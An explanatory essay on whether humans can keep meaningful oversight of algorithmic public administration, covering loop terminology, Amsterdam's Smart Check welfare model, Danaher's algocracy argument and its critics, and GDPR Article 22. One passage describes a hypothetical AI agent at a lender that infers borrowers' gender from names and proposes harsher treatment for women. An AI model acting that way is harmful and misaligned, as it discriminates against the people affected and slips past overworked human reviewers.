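# Whether humans can stay "on the loop" in algorithmic government: review, enhancement and the cost in efficiency

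## Algorithmic government and the place of humans in it

Algorithmic governance is public decision-making in which algorithms gather and process the information and shape, recommend or make the decision. An algorithm here is a set of step-by-step instructions that a computer follows to turn inputs into an output. Tax agencies use algorithms to choose whom to audit, welfare offices to find claims that need a closer look, and some police forces to estimate who will reoffend. According to a Cambridge chapter on the use of algorithmic systems by public administrations, public bodies increasingly rely on these systems, a practice also called "algorithmic regulation".

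Governments adopt algorithmic systems mostly for practical reasons. The philosopher John Danaher, in *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016), gives the example of tax evasion. Revenue agencies are often short of staff, and their employees cannot always see the connections between separate pools of financial data. A program can search those pools continuously and recommend audits. Danaher also cites research in which algorithms predicted better than human experts in certain fields, and the legal scholar Tal Zarsky's argument that automation can protect minorities because it leaves less room for officials' hunches and unconscious bias. Danaher does not endorse Zarsky's argument, since programmers can build their own biases into the code, but he thinks careful design could reduce the problem.

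Danaher calls this way of governing "algocracy", a term he took from sociology. Aneesh had used it in *Global Labor* (2009) to explain how software does much of the organising when companies spread programming work across continents and no manager can supervise it directly. A bureaucracy runs on legal rules, a market on prices and an algocracy on code. Danaher applies the term to any governance system in which algorithms collect and organise the information for decisions, and so structure and limit how people can take part. He uses it neutrally and does not mean that computers seize power. An algocracy can also operate within a bureaucracy. A welfare office whose caseworkers see only the files a program has selected for them is algocratic to that extent, even if an official signs every decision.

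### One benefit claim, from data to decision

Until recently, an employee of the city of Amsterdam would read each application for subsistence benefit and decide whether a colleague with greater powers should investigate it. In 2023 the city began a pilot in which an algorithm called Smart Check helped with this initial screening, according to the city's entry in the Dutch government's register of algorithms. The city hoped to subject fewer people to needless investigations and to keep the benefit affordable.

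A system like this starts processing a claim with data from the applicant's form and from public records. Before she applies, people have already chosen which records to use and which past cases the program would learn from. People can also step in when the records disagree. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, gives the example in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) of a claimant whose income records conflict with the income she declared. A welfare system should alert a person to such a case and, where necessary, hand it over. The EDPS warns against assuming that it will, because a program may have no mechanism for passing on the cases it handles badly.

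A model then turns the data into an estimate. Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom that analysed Smart Check, explains that the city designed the model to replicate the first screening by staff. Such a model can imitate what screeners used to flag, picking up their habits along with their skill, or predict which claims an investigation would find to contain mistakes. Whoever chooses between these aims probably has more influence over the results than any caseworker who later handles a single file.

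The estimate is usually a score. Rotterdam gave welfare recipients a risk score between 2017 and 2021, and those with the highest scores faced investigation, according to the web page *rotterdam risk score*. A score has no effect until someone sets a threshold for acting on it. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 claims contain a serious mistake. A high threshold might flag 100 claims and find 30 of the mistakes, but the office would also investigate 70 people whose claims were in order. A lower one might flag 300 claims and find 45 of the mistakes, but the office would then investigate 255 people whose claims were in order. No statistical method can determine which is better, because that depends on how much weight the office gives to lost money and to the distress of people who did nothing wrong. Whoever sets the threshold decides this for all 1,000 claimants at once.

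The last step is the action. Smart Check sent a flagged application to an investigator, who could ask for bank statements, call the applicant in for a meeting or visit her home. A person still decided the claim, but by then the algorithm had helped to cause an investigation, which Lighthouse Reports describes as stressful and sometimes traumatising.

Darapaneni, Padmaja and Chaithra (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, divide the step from score to action into prediction, recommendation, decision and execution, and hold people answerable for something different at each stage. A prediction must be accurate and fair, and a recommendation must rest on permissible grounds. The person who decides must use judgement rather than adopt the recommendation by reflex. Execution raises the questions of who has authority and whether anyone can undo the result. In practice the stages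 are hard to separate. When a caseworker reads "investigate" on a screen, that recommendation already reflects a series of choices about which data matter and what follows from them, and the EDPS observes that these choices can steer her without her noticing.

People take part at every step, from designing the model to evaluating it afterwards. In *Humans in the Loop*, Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) criticise lawmakers for tending to focus on the one individual involved in a particular decision and overlook everyone else who shaped it. "Is there a human involved?" is also a poor question to ask a public body, because the answer is always yes.

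### In, on, out of and over the loop

The human's position is usually described in relation to a loop. *Humanwashing* (2026) traces the phrase to control engineering, where a sensor measures something, a controller compares the reading with a target and an actuator makes the correction, repeatedly. An engineer can put a person into that circuit. The three-way version that policy writers now use comes from the debate on military drones and other robotic weapons, and is set out in Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012). With a human in the loop, a weapon selects targets and uses force only on a human command. With a human on the loop, the weapon does both by itself while an operator watches and can override it. With the human out of the loop, it acts with no human input. The US Air Force, which Human Rights Watch quotes, expected people to move from being in the loop to being on it.

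Danaher applies the terms to tax enforcement. In his in-the-loop version, algorithms select people for audit, but only when an official asks them to. In the on-the-loop version, they sort data continuously and automatically issue recommendations, arrest warrants or court summonses. In the out-of-the-loop version, officials leave everything to the machines. Danaher adds, however, that in the on-the-loop version human agents would carry out the results and choose whether to follow them. This blurs the distinction between in and on the loop, because if nothing happens to a taxpayer until an official chooses to act, the official's command is as necessary as the drone operator's.

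Baum and Laux (2026) offer a sharper test in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*. A person is in the loop if the process cannot produce a decision without her, and on the loop if it runs by default and she can only stop or change it. Someone whose signature is compulsory is therefore in the loop, however routine signing has become. By this test, Danaher's first two versions both have a human in the loop, one who starts the search and one who acts on its results. A tax system with a human on the loop would send the summons unless an official withdrew it in time. Baum and Laux argue that the human's role changes in kind between "the computer acts if the human approves" and "the human has a limited time to veto", which an influential scale of automation levels places side by side, as though the second were only slightly more automatic. Their view seems right for a taxpayer, because if the official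 is off sick, the first system does nothing and the second sends the summons.

Even this test depends on where one decides the process begins and ends. The tax system runs without anyone if the process is ranking taxpayers by risk, but not if it is auditing a taxpayer. Crootof and colleagues make the same point with a lift, which has no human in the loop if its task is to travel to the requested floor, but has one if the task includes choosing the floor. They also use "in the loop" broadly enough to include people whom others would place "on the loop". Two careful writers can therefore label the same office differently, and *Humanwashing* fairly objects that describing a human as in, on or beside the loop tells a reader little about who controls what.

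The labels are even less useful for judging whether human control works, because they describe only a person's place in the process. Human Rights Watch describes an American system for shooting down incoming rockets whose operator has about half a second to veto the computer. It counts weapons with very little supervision as effectively out of the loop, whatever their official description. A benefits officer with hundreds of files to approve before the evening may be in a similar position.

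A newer label, "over the loop", covers people who set the system's objectives and review its aggregate performance without handling individual cases. The Spanish government's open-data portal, datos.gob.es (2026), describes much the same role as "human in command". It gives the example of an administration that lets AI prioritise inspections while the responsible officials define the purpose, approve the rules, audit the results and can suspend the system. Amsterdam used this kind of control on Smart Check. *Inside Amsterdam's 'Responsible' Algorithm* (Rainforest Journalism Fund, 2025) reports that testing revealed biases, including one against women, and that they persisted in the live pilot after the city revised the model. The city then scrapped the system, which no individual caseworker could have done. Baum and Laux point out, however, that periodic review changes how the system treats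 later cases and comes too late for the one already decided.

Applied to a benefit claim, the positions look roughly like this. The weaknesses of the first three are those that Darapaneni and colleagues list.

| Position | What happens to the claim | Typical weakness |
|---|---|---|
| In the loop | A program drafts the decision; it has no effect until an employee signs | Approval turns into rubber-stamping when cases pile up |
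| On the loop | The program decides; an employee follows the alerts and can step in | Attention fades, and there are too many alerts |
| Over the loop | The program decides; managers set its limits and study the overall results | Harm to an individual comes to light late |
| Out of the loop | The program decides and nobody watches | Nobody is there to correct a mistake as it happens |

An office can combine different forms of human oversight. Darapaneni and colleagues favour matching the oversight to the stakes, with periodic review of the whole system, monitoring of most cases, and individual approval of cases that exceed a certain value or involve vulnerable people.

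### Rules, learned models and language models

What a person can do in any of these positions depends on the software. The simplest kind follows rules that people wrote, and the EDPS stresses that automated decision-making does not require AI. Another entry by the City of Amsterdam in the algorithm register describes a program that fetches a household's data, adds up the figures and compares them with the rules. An employee would do the same by hand, so an official who doubts the result can redo the sum. The city planned to use the program in October 2025 only for households whose composition had not changed.

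In a learned model, a training procedure derives the rules from a large set of past cases, rather than a person writing them. How easily a person can follow the outcome varies a good deal between models. Smart Check used an Explainable Boosting Machine, which calculates a separate contribution for each characteristic of the applicant and essentially adds them up, so a caseworker can see which characteristics raised the score. Other learned models combine hundreds of factors in ways that no one can trace.

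Danaher, following Zarsky, calls a system interpretable if someone can reduce it to an explanation in human language, as with a short table of points for each risk factor. A system is opaque if people cannot follow its reasons. Opacity differs from secrecy, since a vendor can keep a simple formula secret, and a city can publish every line of an opaque model without making it any clearer to the person it affects. A system can also become opaque without any single component being hard to understand, because programmers add new algorithms to old ones and the output depends on the whole combination. *Understanding the Affordances and Constraints of Explainable AI in Safety-Critical Contexts*, a case study of a black-box model that a large Dutch city once used to detect welfare fraud, accordingly treats explainability as a requirement for the entire decision-making system, including its institutions.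 Even an interpretable system can be biased, as Smart Check was.

Tools built on language models, which can read and write documents, further complicate human oversight. datos.gob.es sketches a benefit procedure in which AI extracts the facts from an applicant's papers, checks them against other systems and drafts the decision for an employee to sign. Such a tool may produce no score or threshold to inspect, and it influences the decision through what the draft includes and omits. Darapaneni and colleagues imagine an AI agent, a program that plans and acts with some independence, working for a lender whose records have no field for gender. The agent infers from names that certain borrowers are women and proposes harsher treatment for them than for others at the same level of risk, while a human reviews some three hundred proposals a day. Darapaneni and colleagues argue that people cannot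 approve every action an agent takes on a long task and must instead place gates on whole classes of action.

### What people would have to keep

The question is whether people can keep the power to change decisions in algorithmic government without giving up the speed, accuracy and consistency for which public bodies adopted the algorithms. An office would lose most of those gains if officials decided every case from scratch. It could keep them by automating every decision and having officials merely sign off, but Danaher rejects this because a process that people can neither understand nor take part in loses some of its right to coerce them. The pressure to automate fully nevertheless grows as the software improves. datos.gob.es raises the question of whether monitoring still makes sense once a model is 99 per cent accurate. At that rate, a programme that handles a million claims a year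 would make ten thousand wrong decisions, but a reviewer would find, on average, ninety-nine sound decisions for each mistake.

Danaher examines four ways of keeping people involved. The law can require human review of automated decisions. Biomedical enhancement might improve the mental capacities of citizens and officials so that they can follow more of what the systems do. Citizens could use monitoring technology to watch the authorities, a practice known as sousveillance, or they could each have an AI assistant to interpret the government's algorithms. Danaher doubts that any of these would succeed alone but allows that some combination might. Lawyers and computer scientists have since worked on what review needs to be more than a formality: reviewers with the time and authority to disagree, records that let an outsider reconstruct a decision, and evidence that the checking catches enough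 errors to be worthwhile. Others would place the main control earlier, when an agency asks to use an algorithm.

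## Why legitimate government may need human participation and understanding

All of these proposals assume that people should keep a part in public decisions. If a program decides benefit claims more accurately than caseworkers do, it is not obvious what claimants lose when it replaces them. Danaher argues that the decisions lose some of their legitimacy, the property that gives a public decision procedure the right to coerce people. For example, a tax office can take money from people's wages and a court can imprison them without their consent, which would be crimes if a private person did them.

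Critics of automated decisions often appeal to legitimacy, but *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation* (2024) argues that most have not engaged with political philosophers' work on the subject. Danaher does, and how far his argument succeeds depends on which account of legitimacy one accepts.

### Results, procedures or both

A pure instrumentalist judges a procedure only by its results. On this view, a tax system is legitimate to the extent that it achieves its aims, such as collecting what people owe. A pure proceduralist doubts that anyone can know the ideal result in advance, and looks for virtues in the procedure itself, such as whether the people it affects can understand it and have a say. A mixed account considers both the results and the virtues of the procedure.

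Danaher prefers the mixed account because the pure ones have odd implications. Someone who cared only about results could defend cruelty to witnesses if it made verdicts more accurate, and someone who cared only about procedure could defend a respectful process that plainly led to a bad decision. The mixed account also avoids having to settle whether a witness's suffering belongs to the procedure or to its results, because the suffering counts against the system either way.

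In *Epistemic Proceduralism and Democratic Authority*, the philosopher David Estlund (2009) arrives at a mixed account by asking why people do not make laws by tossing a coin. A coin toss is perfectly fair, since everyone has the same zero chance of changing the result, and it is much cheaper than an election. If democracy were valuable only because it is fair, a coin toss would do just as well, but hardly anyone believes it would. Estlund infers that people want decisions to respond to citizens' opinions because they expect those opinions to be at least somewhat better than chance.

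Estlund uses the jury as his model. When a jury convicts someone after a proper trial, the jailer has a duty not to release her, even if he thinks she is innocent. When it acquits her, her neighbours have a duty not to punish her themselves. These duties hold, within limits, even if the jury was wrong, but they would not hold if juries decided at random. Estlund thinks democratic laws bind people in a similar way. Their authority comes from the procedure that produced them, in part because that procedure tends to get things right. Most people have never consented to their government's authority, but he thinks it can still bind them if refusing consent would have been morally wrong.

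### Estlund's argument about rule by those who know

Once accuracy counts, there is an obvious case for giving power to whoever is most accurate. Estlund's name for such a system is epistocracy, rule by those who know more. Danaher sets out the argument for it in four steps:

1. There are outcomes, independent of any procedure, by which people should judge whether a public decision procedure is legitimate.
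2. In any society, some people have better knowledge of those outcomes than others.
3. If there are such people, procedures are more likely to be legitimate when they have sole or predominant authority.
4. Procedures are therefore more likely to be legitimate when an elite of knowers holds authority.

Estlund rejects the conclusion, but he thinks democrats have often attacked the wrong step. Some deny the first step, holding that claims about what a government ought to do are neither true nor false. Estlund argues in *Making truth safe for democracy* that this makes the case against authoritarian rule depend on a philosophical position that will always be controversial. The second step is also hard to deny, because nearly everyone believes that some people have much worse political judgement than others.

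Estlund instead attacks the third step, which he says commits the "expert/boss fallacy". A doctor's skill does not give her the right to operate without the patient's consent. Political experts have no such consent, so Estlund says that to answer the question "what makes you boss?" they would need a justification acceptable to every "qualified" point of view. Many mistaken views qualify, though the belief that one's own race should rule the others does not. Even if the pope has direct knowledge of God's will, that does not entitle a state to coerce atheists on the basis of Catholic doctrine. No expert's standing is plain enough for all reasonable citizens to accept it.

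The hardest case for this reply is John Stuart Mill's moderate proposal to give everyone a vote and educated people more than one. Estlund, in *Why Not Epistocracy*, grants that education helps people to rule wisely, but replies that the educated may share some other trait that cancels the benefit, such as being disproportionately rich or white. A government could correct for that by giving the extra votes to a representative sample of the educated. An objector could still suspect that the sample contained a higher proportion of racists than the general population, which nobody could realistically test, or that it had some harmful trait nobody had thought of. Estlund does not think such a suspicion is crazy or vicious, given how privileged groups have ruled in the past, so it is enough to defeat the proposal even if it is false.

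A similar suspicion is reasonable about many algorithms. An agency may say that its model is the best way to choose which claims to investigate, and a claimant may suspect that the model has a bias no one has found. Tests of Amsterdam's Smart Check did find one. But an agency can check a model's predictions against what investigators later discover, which nobody can do with political wisdom, so good tests should make the suspicion less reasonable. Tests do not settle what the model should be used to detect, such as whether an honest slip on a form should count as a "mistake" worth investigating. That is a political question, and people can reasonably disagree with the agency's answer however accurate the model is.

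In *Estlund on Epistocracy*, Lippert-Rasmussen (2012) argues that Estlund's reply does not block every form of the argument for epistocracy. He also points out that epistocracy does not require a permanent class of wise rulers, since people might have better knowledge about only a few decisions, or only for a short time. Danaher uses this broader idea to link epistocracy to algorithms.

### Danaher's parallel argument

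On the broader definition, a society moves towards epistocracy whenever it favours certain decision-makers because they know better. A tax office that defers to a program because it finds more evasion than the staff do is favouring the program for the same reason. Danaher builds a shorter argument on this parallel:

1. Legitimate decision procedures must allow people to participate in them and to comprehend them.
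2. Growing reliance on algocratic systems limits people's participation and comprehension.
3. Reliance on such systems is therefore a threat to legitimate decision-making.

The first premise comes from Estlund's requirement that the state justify its procedures with reasons that people can accept, since people cannot accept or reject reasons they cannot follow. Human experts can also fail to meet this requirement. They may know more than they can put into words, or be unable to explain themselves to the public. People may also keep deferring to experts long after everyone has forgotten why they deserved it. Danaher thinks that algorithms are even more likely to fail, and that this can happen without anyone choosing it. For example, an office might adopt one program after another because each is fast and accurate, until nobody understands how the whole system works.

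Danaher illustrates this with Amazon's warehouses. People used to stock warehouses by putting similar goods together, such as books with books, and anyone could learn the arrangement. Amazon began using a "chaotic storage" algorithm, which gives each item a barcode and assigns it to whatever shelf has room, so very different products end up side by side. The method apparently wastes less and moves stock faster. But a worker filling an order needs the algorithm to plot a route to the goods, even if she knows what the system is for and roughly how it works. Danaher calls this sort of dependence "invisible barbed wire", a phrase he borrows from the writer Evgeny Morozov.

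The warehouse example shows well how people can come to depend on a system whose purpose they all understand and like. It illustrates opacity less well, because the rule for placing an item is simple and the worker's only difficulty is that she would have to remember too many items. A model that refuses someone a benefit may be opaque in a more troubling way, because even a person with unlimited time and a perfect memory might find nothing in it that she could recognise as a reason. The warehouse also cannot fine or imprison anyone, so legitimacy in Danaher's sense is not at stake there.

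Danaher distinguishes this opacity concern from what he calls the hiddenness concern, that governments and companies collect and use people's data covertly and without their consent. Hiddenness is a privacy problem, and courts have dealt with it. In 2014 the European Court of Justice struck down a directive that required telecoms companies to store customer data for up to two years, because it seriously interfered with private life. Such a ruling doesn't address opacity. A welfare office could tell a claimant about every record it holds on her and ask her permission to use each one, and she might still not know why the program gave her a high score. Danaher complains that the few earlier writers on opacity often treated it as a privacy problem.

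### How much people need to understand

Danaher argues that if the state is to respect citizens as moral equals, they must be able to scrutinise the factors that a system uses and argue about them. It would therefore not be enough for taxpayers to know that a program picks out probable evaders, as the warehouse workers know that theirs saves space. He adds that citizens do not need an extremely fine-grained understanding. This leaves a wide range between knowing a program's purpose and understanding its source code, and he does not say how much understanding is enough.

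An American case supports his point about the slogan. In March 2025 the US State Department announced "Catch and Revoke", a policy of using AI to search foreign students' social media for signs of support for terrorist groups and cancelling visas on that basis. *Beyond Transparency*, by the political theorist Zeynep Pamuk, cites reports of 1,400 revocations in the first month and a half. The public knew what the system was for, but the students saw no evidence against them, and the government did not explain what part the AI had played in the decisions. If the program had wrongly flagged a student for reporting on a protest, she could not have challenged the mistake, because she would not have known that her reporting was the reason.

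Pamuk asks what kind of explanation would help. One popular proposal is the counterfactual explanation, which states what would have to change for a person to get a different result. An immigration service might tell an applicant that it would have granted her a residence permit if she had had more money in the bank. The applicant can act on that, but she doesn't learn whether the rule is sensible. Pamuk also worries that such advice gives the state more power over the people who receive it. She imagines parents getting advice from a child protection algorithm to seek mental health treatment or move house if they want to keep their child. They would have little choice but to obey, whether or not the advice made sense to them.

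Publishing everything about the model would help experts from private companies far more than the public, because most citizens could do nothing with its architecture and parameters. Pamuk favours a "system-level justification" that ordinary people can follow. It would use standards that people have settled politically to defend how the system distributes benefits and burdens, and it would make clear who is responsible. Amsterdam, for example, would have had to say which groups were likely to face needless investigations and why it found that acceptable. This seems the right sort of information for voters and journalists, but it would be less useful to a claimant under investigation, who also needs to know what counted against her.

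Even a clear explanation takes time to absorb. In *Legitimacy and automated decisions*, a direct reply to Danaher, the philosopher Bartek Chomanski (2022) imagines a city that must consult the public before it changes a law. The city invites everyone to a meeting that people can reach only by helicopter. It has formally kept its rule, but almost nobody would say it had consulted the public. Chomanski thinks a government makes the same mistake if it calls an algorithm comprehensible because anyone could in principle learn the skills to understand it.

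He adds that most people have good reason not to learn them. A single vote rarely changes anything, and someone who never expects to meet the child protection service gains little from studying its software. When some cities introduced mapping software so that residents could take part in planning, participation did not rise, probably for this reason. The people whom welfare algorithms affect most have a motive to learn but are the least likely to have the money and time.

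Chomanski therefore proposes a weaker first premise. If people cannot comprehend a decision or take an informed part in it, that is a reason to think it less legitimate, and the government has to offer a countervailing reason. This makes legitimacy a matter of degree. The weaker premise fits Danaher's position better than his original one does, because his mixed account allows good results to make up for some loss of participation, so participation cannot be a requirement for every legitimate procedure.

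### Whether government by people is any clearer

No citizen understands the reasons for all the decisions that affect her. Tax codes ran to thousands of pages before anyone automated them, and people have always relied on experts to interpret them. Danaher accepts this but denies that it excuses algorithms. He regards the reliance on experts as a compromise that people should end if they can, and fears that data-mining will widen the gap between experts and everyone else.

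Chomanski takes the comparison much further, arguing that people who complain that algorithms are opaque are comparing them with an imaginary judge. He tells a series of stories about a Queen Oona who judges criminal cases. An ideal Oona weighs the evidence and then explains her reasons accurately. Chomanski argues that real judges fall short of this, citing research in which juvenile court judges passed harsher sentences after the local football team had unexpectedly lost. He also cites a review by Jane Goodman-Delahunty and Siegfried Sporer, which found that the reasons judges give for their sentences are not a reliable guide to what influenced them. In one study, judges setting bail said they had considered many things, including the defendant's ties to the community, but they had mostly followed the prosecutor's recommendation.

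Chomanski then gives the realistic Oona a sage, who stands for the algorithm. The sage states how likely the defendant is to be guilty but never explains why. Oona judges more accurately with this advice than without it, which seems a clear gain. With experience, she might develop a knack of her own and become more accurate still, though she could not always say how she reached her verdicts. Chomanski expects readers to welcome this too. Alternatively, she might never develop the knack but reach the same accuracy by deferring to the sage whenever they disagree. He thinks anyone who accepts the knack should also accept the deference, because Oona is equally accurate in both cases and in both cannot give reasons for some of her decisions.

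The research on judges is a difficulty for Danaher because it suggests that replacing an official with an algorithm may reduce the public's understanding less than he supposes. The last step of the Oona argument is weaker. Chomanski says the two cases are otherwise alike, but when Oona defers to the sage instead of using her own skill, the person who holds the office no longer makes the decision. He also explicitly sets aside the possibility that the more accurate adviser is the more biased one.

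Stated reasons are useful even when they are not the real ones. If a judge writes that she refused bail because the defendant had no ties to the community, he can bring his employer and his mother to the appeal to show that he does. If he received only a score, he would have no stated reason to contest. A program that gave a justification for each decision would also help him if he could check that justification, even if it did not describe how the program had worked.

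Pamuk points out that someone facing an official can plead her case in person, and that the official's advice is more likely to make sense to her than a program's. When people follow an algorithm's advice, they also make its predictions more accurate, which makes the system harder to reform. The Regulatory Review's *The Political Limits of Algorithmic Governance* (2025) adds that officials disagree with one another, and that a liberal state depends on this capacity for internal resistance. If an order to cancel a thousand visas has to pass through many officials, some of them may object, whereas a program would carry it out. But officials can also use this freedom badly, for example by quietly obstructing an applicant whose accent they dislike.

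### Whether governments could build systems that people understand

Relying more on algorithms would do little harm to comprehension if public bodies used only systems that people could follow. Danaher accepts that using only such systems may be possible in principle, but gives three reasons to expect it to be very hard.

The first is legal secrecy. Companies protect their software as a trade secret, and agencies fear that people will cheat a system if they know how it works. A Wisconsin judge cited a risk score from a commercial program called COMPAS when he sentenced Eric Loomis to six years in prison, although neither Loomis nor his lawyer could see how the program had calculated the score. Legislators could change the rules that allow this, but Danaher expects powerful companies and agencies to resist. He also mentions the legal scholars Danielle Citron and Frank Pasquale, who looked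 at credit scoring and dismissed the fear of cheating for lack of credible evidence.

The second obstacle is machine learning. When a model derives its own rules, its programmers often cannot explain why it produced a particular output. Danaher wrote in 2016 that researchers were working on more interpretable methods, but that these seemed to involve trade-offs. He also noted that "interpretable" often meant interpretable to other specialists, which is not good enough for politics.

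The third obstacle is that new programs are layered on old ones. Even if one person could take the resulting system apart and understand it all, this would take an extremely long time.

Smart Check, a learned model whose scores caseworkers could read and outsiders could examine, is some evidence that Danaher was too pessimistic about the first two. A city that wants an understandable model can apparently have one, at least for a task of that size. Layering looks harder to prevent, because it builds up over decades and no single purchase causes it. The premise that algorithms limit comprehension is therefore best read as a prediction about what governments will do if nothing stops them, and a law could make that prediction less accurate.

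Another objection is that the real threat comes from the people who design the systems. Politicians set an aim such as "efficiency" or "crime reduction", and programmers turn it into code that hardly anyone else can read. Danaher replies that some systems may become too complex even for their designers. When the designers do understand a system, he argues, power has passed to a small group of experts, which is the epistocracy that Estlund warned about, and citizens are no better off.

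But which of these has happened matters a good deal for a citizen's remedies. A parliamentary committee can summon and question the official who chose the threshold, but nobody can question a pattern that emerged from a million past cases. Pamuk emphasizes the moral and political choices that people make when they design and deploy a system. Much of what is objectionable about a welfare algorithm probably lies in such choices, which a public body could explain without any new technology.

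### The argument from results and Zarsky's argument from fairness

An instrumentalist can accept everything so far and still reject Danaher's conclusion. If requiring an audit system that the public can understand lets more tax evasion through, hospitals lose money and patients suffer. A family that goes hungry because an official lost its file gets little comfort from knowing how the office works. Danaher takes this objection seriously and thinks that people who want better outcomes would in many cases do well to defer to an algocratic system, though how much outcomes improve varies from field to field. Chomanski goes further and concludes that real voters have little to lose, because governments already impose decisions on people who do not know how officials reached them. On this view, an algorithm should be judged by whether it improves results.

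That conclusion is too hasty, because some people can find out what most voters don't know. Few people study the rules for disability benefit, but a claimant's lawyer or a reporter can, and the rest of the public benefits when they do. If no one can explain a system, even they can't understand it. Judging by results also requires someone to decide which results count. Danaher lets good outcomes compensate for lost participation, but does not say how much they can compensate for. Estlund's account is stricter. A procedure must first be acceptable to all qualified points of view, and accuracy matters only in choosing among the procedures that pass.

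Zarsky's argument that automation can protect minorities is harder for proceduralists to dismiss because it appeals to fairness, which they also value. His example is profiling in the fight against terrorism and crime. If the police single people out, they should do so because those people are more likely to have done something wrong, and an officer's unconscious bias interferes with that judgement. Danaher reports that Zarsky even suggests many people feel uneasy about automation because, as members of a privileged majority, they can expect a human officer, but not a machine, to be biased in their favour.

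This may be true of some critics, but an objection made from a bad motive can still be right. The protection also depends on how people build the system, as the bias in Smart Check showed. Zarsky could answer that Amsterdam found that bias because it could run the model on many cases and count the results. Testing the hunches of several dozen caseworkers this way would be much harder. His claim seems safest in a weaker form, that automation makes unfairness easier to detect if somebody looks for it and has the power to act on it.

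### Whether those who judge should be open to judgment

Mikhail Volkov (2025), in *The root of algocratic illegitimacy*, doubts that opacity is the right foundation for Danaher's argument. He argues that opacity can make government illegitimate, but only because it leads to violations of the public's rights and of obligations owed to the public. An official who hides her reasons fails in a duty, but an algorithm does not seem to have duties in the relevant sense, so the standards that condemn opaque officials apply to it with less force. Volkov concludes that anyone who thinks algocracy is illegitimate needs new grounds for saying so.

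Danaher's argument works best against an imagined state in which algorithms govern. The algocracies he describes are mostly ordinary agencies that use software, and an agency keeps its duties whatever software it buys. For example, a welfare office that owes a claimant reasons must still give them after it installs a program that cannot provide any.

One objection to automated judgment would apply even if the system were transparent. In *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment* (2019), the American legal scholars Kiel Brennan-Marquez and Stephen Henderson expected the usual defence of human judges, that people catch errors which machines miss, to weaken as the technology improved, so they wanted a defence that would last. They argued that in a democracy the people who make decisions should themselves be liable to decisions of the same kind, so that judge and judged could in principle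 change places. They call this role-reversibility, and their main example is the criminal jury. A juror knows that she could one day be on trial herself, with someone like the defendant deciding her fate, and this makes the verdict an act of self-government among equals. A machine would fail this test even if it explained itself perfectly and never made a mistake, because it cannot go to prison.

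Danaher's premises concern whether the person subject to a decision can understand it and take part, while role-reversibility concerns whether the one who decides could ever be in that person's position. When an agency decides applications by a points table alone, everyone may understand the table, but the decision fails role-reversibility because no one who could be in an applicant's position exercises any judgment. A human judge who gives no reasons satisfies role-reversibility but fails Danaher's test.

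The principle fits juries better than it fits most of government. An immigration officer is usually a citizen who will never need a visa for her own country, and a well-paid tax inspector is unlikely to claim subsistence benefit. The officer could have been born elsewhere and the inspector may yet become poor, but the more remote such a possibility is, the less it can influence their decisions. It is also unclear why the person handling the case has to be the one who risks being judged. Legislators who authorise an automated tax audit pay taxes too, and it may select them. Even so, the principle gives a reason for keeping people involved in the most serious decisions, such as criminal verdicts, and that reason would remain even if the software improved. It also implies that officials must judge cases themselves, not just approve whatever the program suggests.

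### Resisting algorithms or accommodating them

If algorithmic government does threaten legitimacy, a society can try to get rid of the algorithms or look for a way to live with them. Danaher calls these resistance and accommodation. Morozov, whose barbed wire metaphor Danaher borrowed, favors resistance and urges people to make the systems a political issue and even to sabotage them.

Danaher thinks that a campaign to block or dismantle algorithmic systems would be difficult and, more importantly, undesirable. It would be difficult because it would have to cover the whole of public decision-making, and because the technology that supplies the data is everywhere. People carry this technology in their pockets and need it for their work, so they stop noticing what else it could be used for, and the devices keep getting smaller.

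Destroying algorithmic systems would be undesirable because even opaque systems can have benefits. Electricity grids that use data to balance supply and demand help countries rely on renewable energy. Audit software brings in money for public services, and a well-made system might treat minorities more fairly than officials do. On a mixed account of legitimacy, these benefits must be weighed against the loss of comprehension and participation. Destroying the systems would mean deciding in advance that the loss always outweighs the benefits. Danaher prefers to keep the systems and look for another way to preserve participation.

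His argument is effective against wholesale resistance but much weaker against refusing a particular system. The weighing he recommends will sometimes favour rejecting the algorithm, especially where its benefits are unproven and people cannot find out how it affected them.

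## Legal rights to have a human review an automated decision

Legislators have used human review more than the other ways of keeping people involved that Danaher examined. European law had already included a right of this kind for two decades when he wrote. The right covers fewer decisions than one might expect. Since 2025, the United Kingdom has loosened it and the European Commission has proposed rewriting it.

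### From French computing law to the GDPR

In 1974 the newspaper *Le Monde* revealed a French government plan, called Safari, to link official files on citizens through a single identity number. The outcry led to a data protection law of 6 January 1978. Under this law, a court could not base a judgment of someone's behaviour even partly on an automated profile of that person. Public offices and companies could use such a profile, but not as the sole basis for a decision. People could also learn and contest the reasoning behind automated results used against them.

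Rijo (2026), in *Explaining automated decision-making*, traces the European rule back to Article 15 of the EU's 1995 Data Protection Directive. That article gave people a general right not to be subject to significant decisions that a computer made alone by evaluating their personal qualities, such as creditworthiness or conduct. The European Commission had warned in 1992 that because a computer's result looks objective, a human decision-maker may give it too much weight and abdicate responsibility. Article 15 did little about that danger because it did not apply when a human made the decision.

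It was also unclear whether the article banned such decisions or only let people object to them. Under the UK's Data Protection Act 1998, which implemented the directive, a person could write to an organisation and forbid it from making decisions about them by computer alone. If they had not done so, the organisation could make such a decision but had to tell them, and they then had 21 days to ask for a new one.

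The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) replaced the directive in May 2018, and Article 22 is its version of the right. The article now explicitly mentions profiling, which means using personal data to evaluate or predict things such as a person's income, health or behaviour. But a program can fall under Article 22 without profiling anyone. For example, Amsterdam's program that adds up a household's income and applies the benefit rules would be covered if no employee took part in the decision.

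### What Article 22 covers

Article 22 of the GDPR applies only to decisions about a person that a computer makes alone and that have legal or "similarly significant" effects. Refusing someone a social benefit has a legal effect. The GDPR's introductory recitals, which guide interpretation but are not binding, give examples of decisions with similarly significant effects, such as refusing an online credit application and rejecting job applicants without human intervention.

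Most arguments about Article 22 are over the word "solely". If an official with real power over the outcome considers the case, the article does not apply, however much she relied on the computer. The regulators' 2017 guidelines made clear that token human involvement does not count.

The other conditions can be just as hard to apply. An investigator decided every claim that Smart Check flagged, so Smart Check itself never refused anyone a benefit. A claimant's lawyer could argue that the flag was itself a decision, because it could lead to a home visit. Whether a home visit affects someone as significantly as a refused loan is arguable, and people who face one probably disagree with the office that sends the investigator.

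When Article 22 does apply, an organisation may still automate the decision in three situations:

- The decision is necessary for a contract with the person.
- EU or national law authorises it and lays down suitable safeguards.
- The person has given explicit consent.

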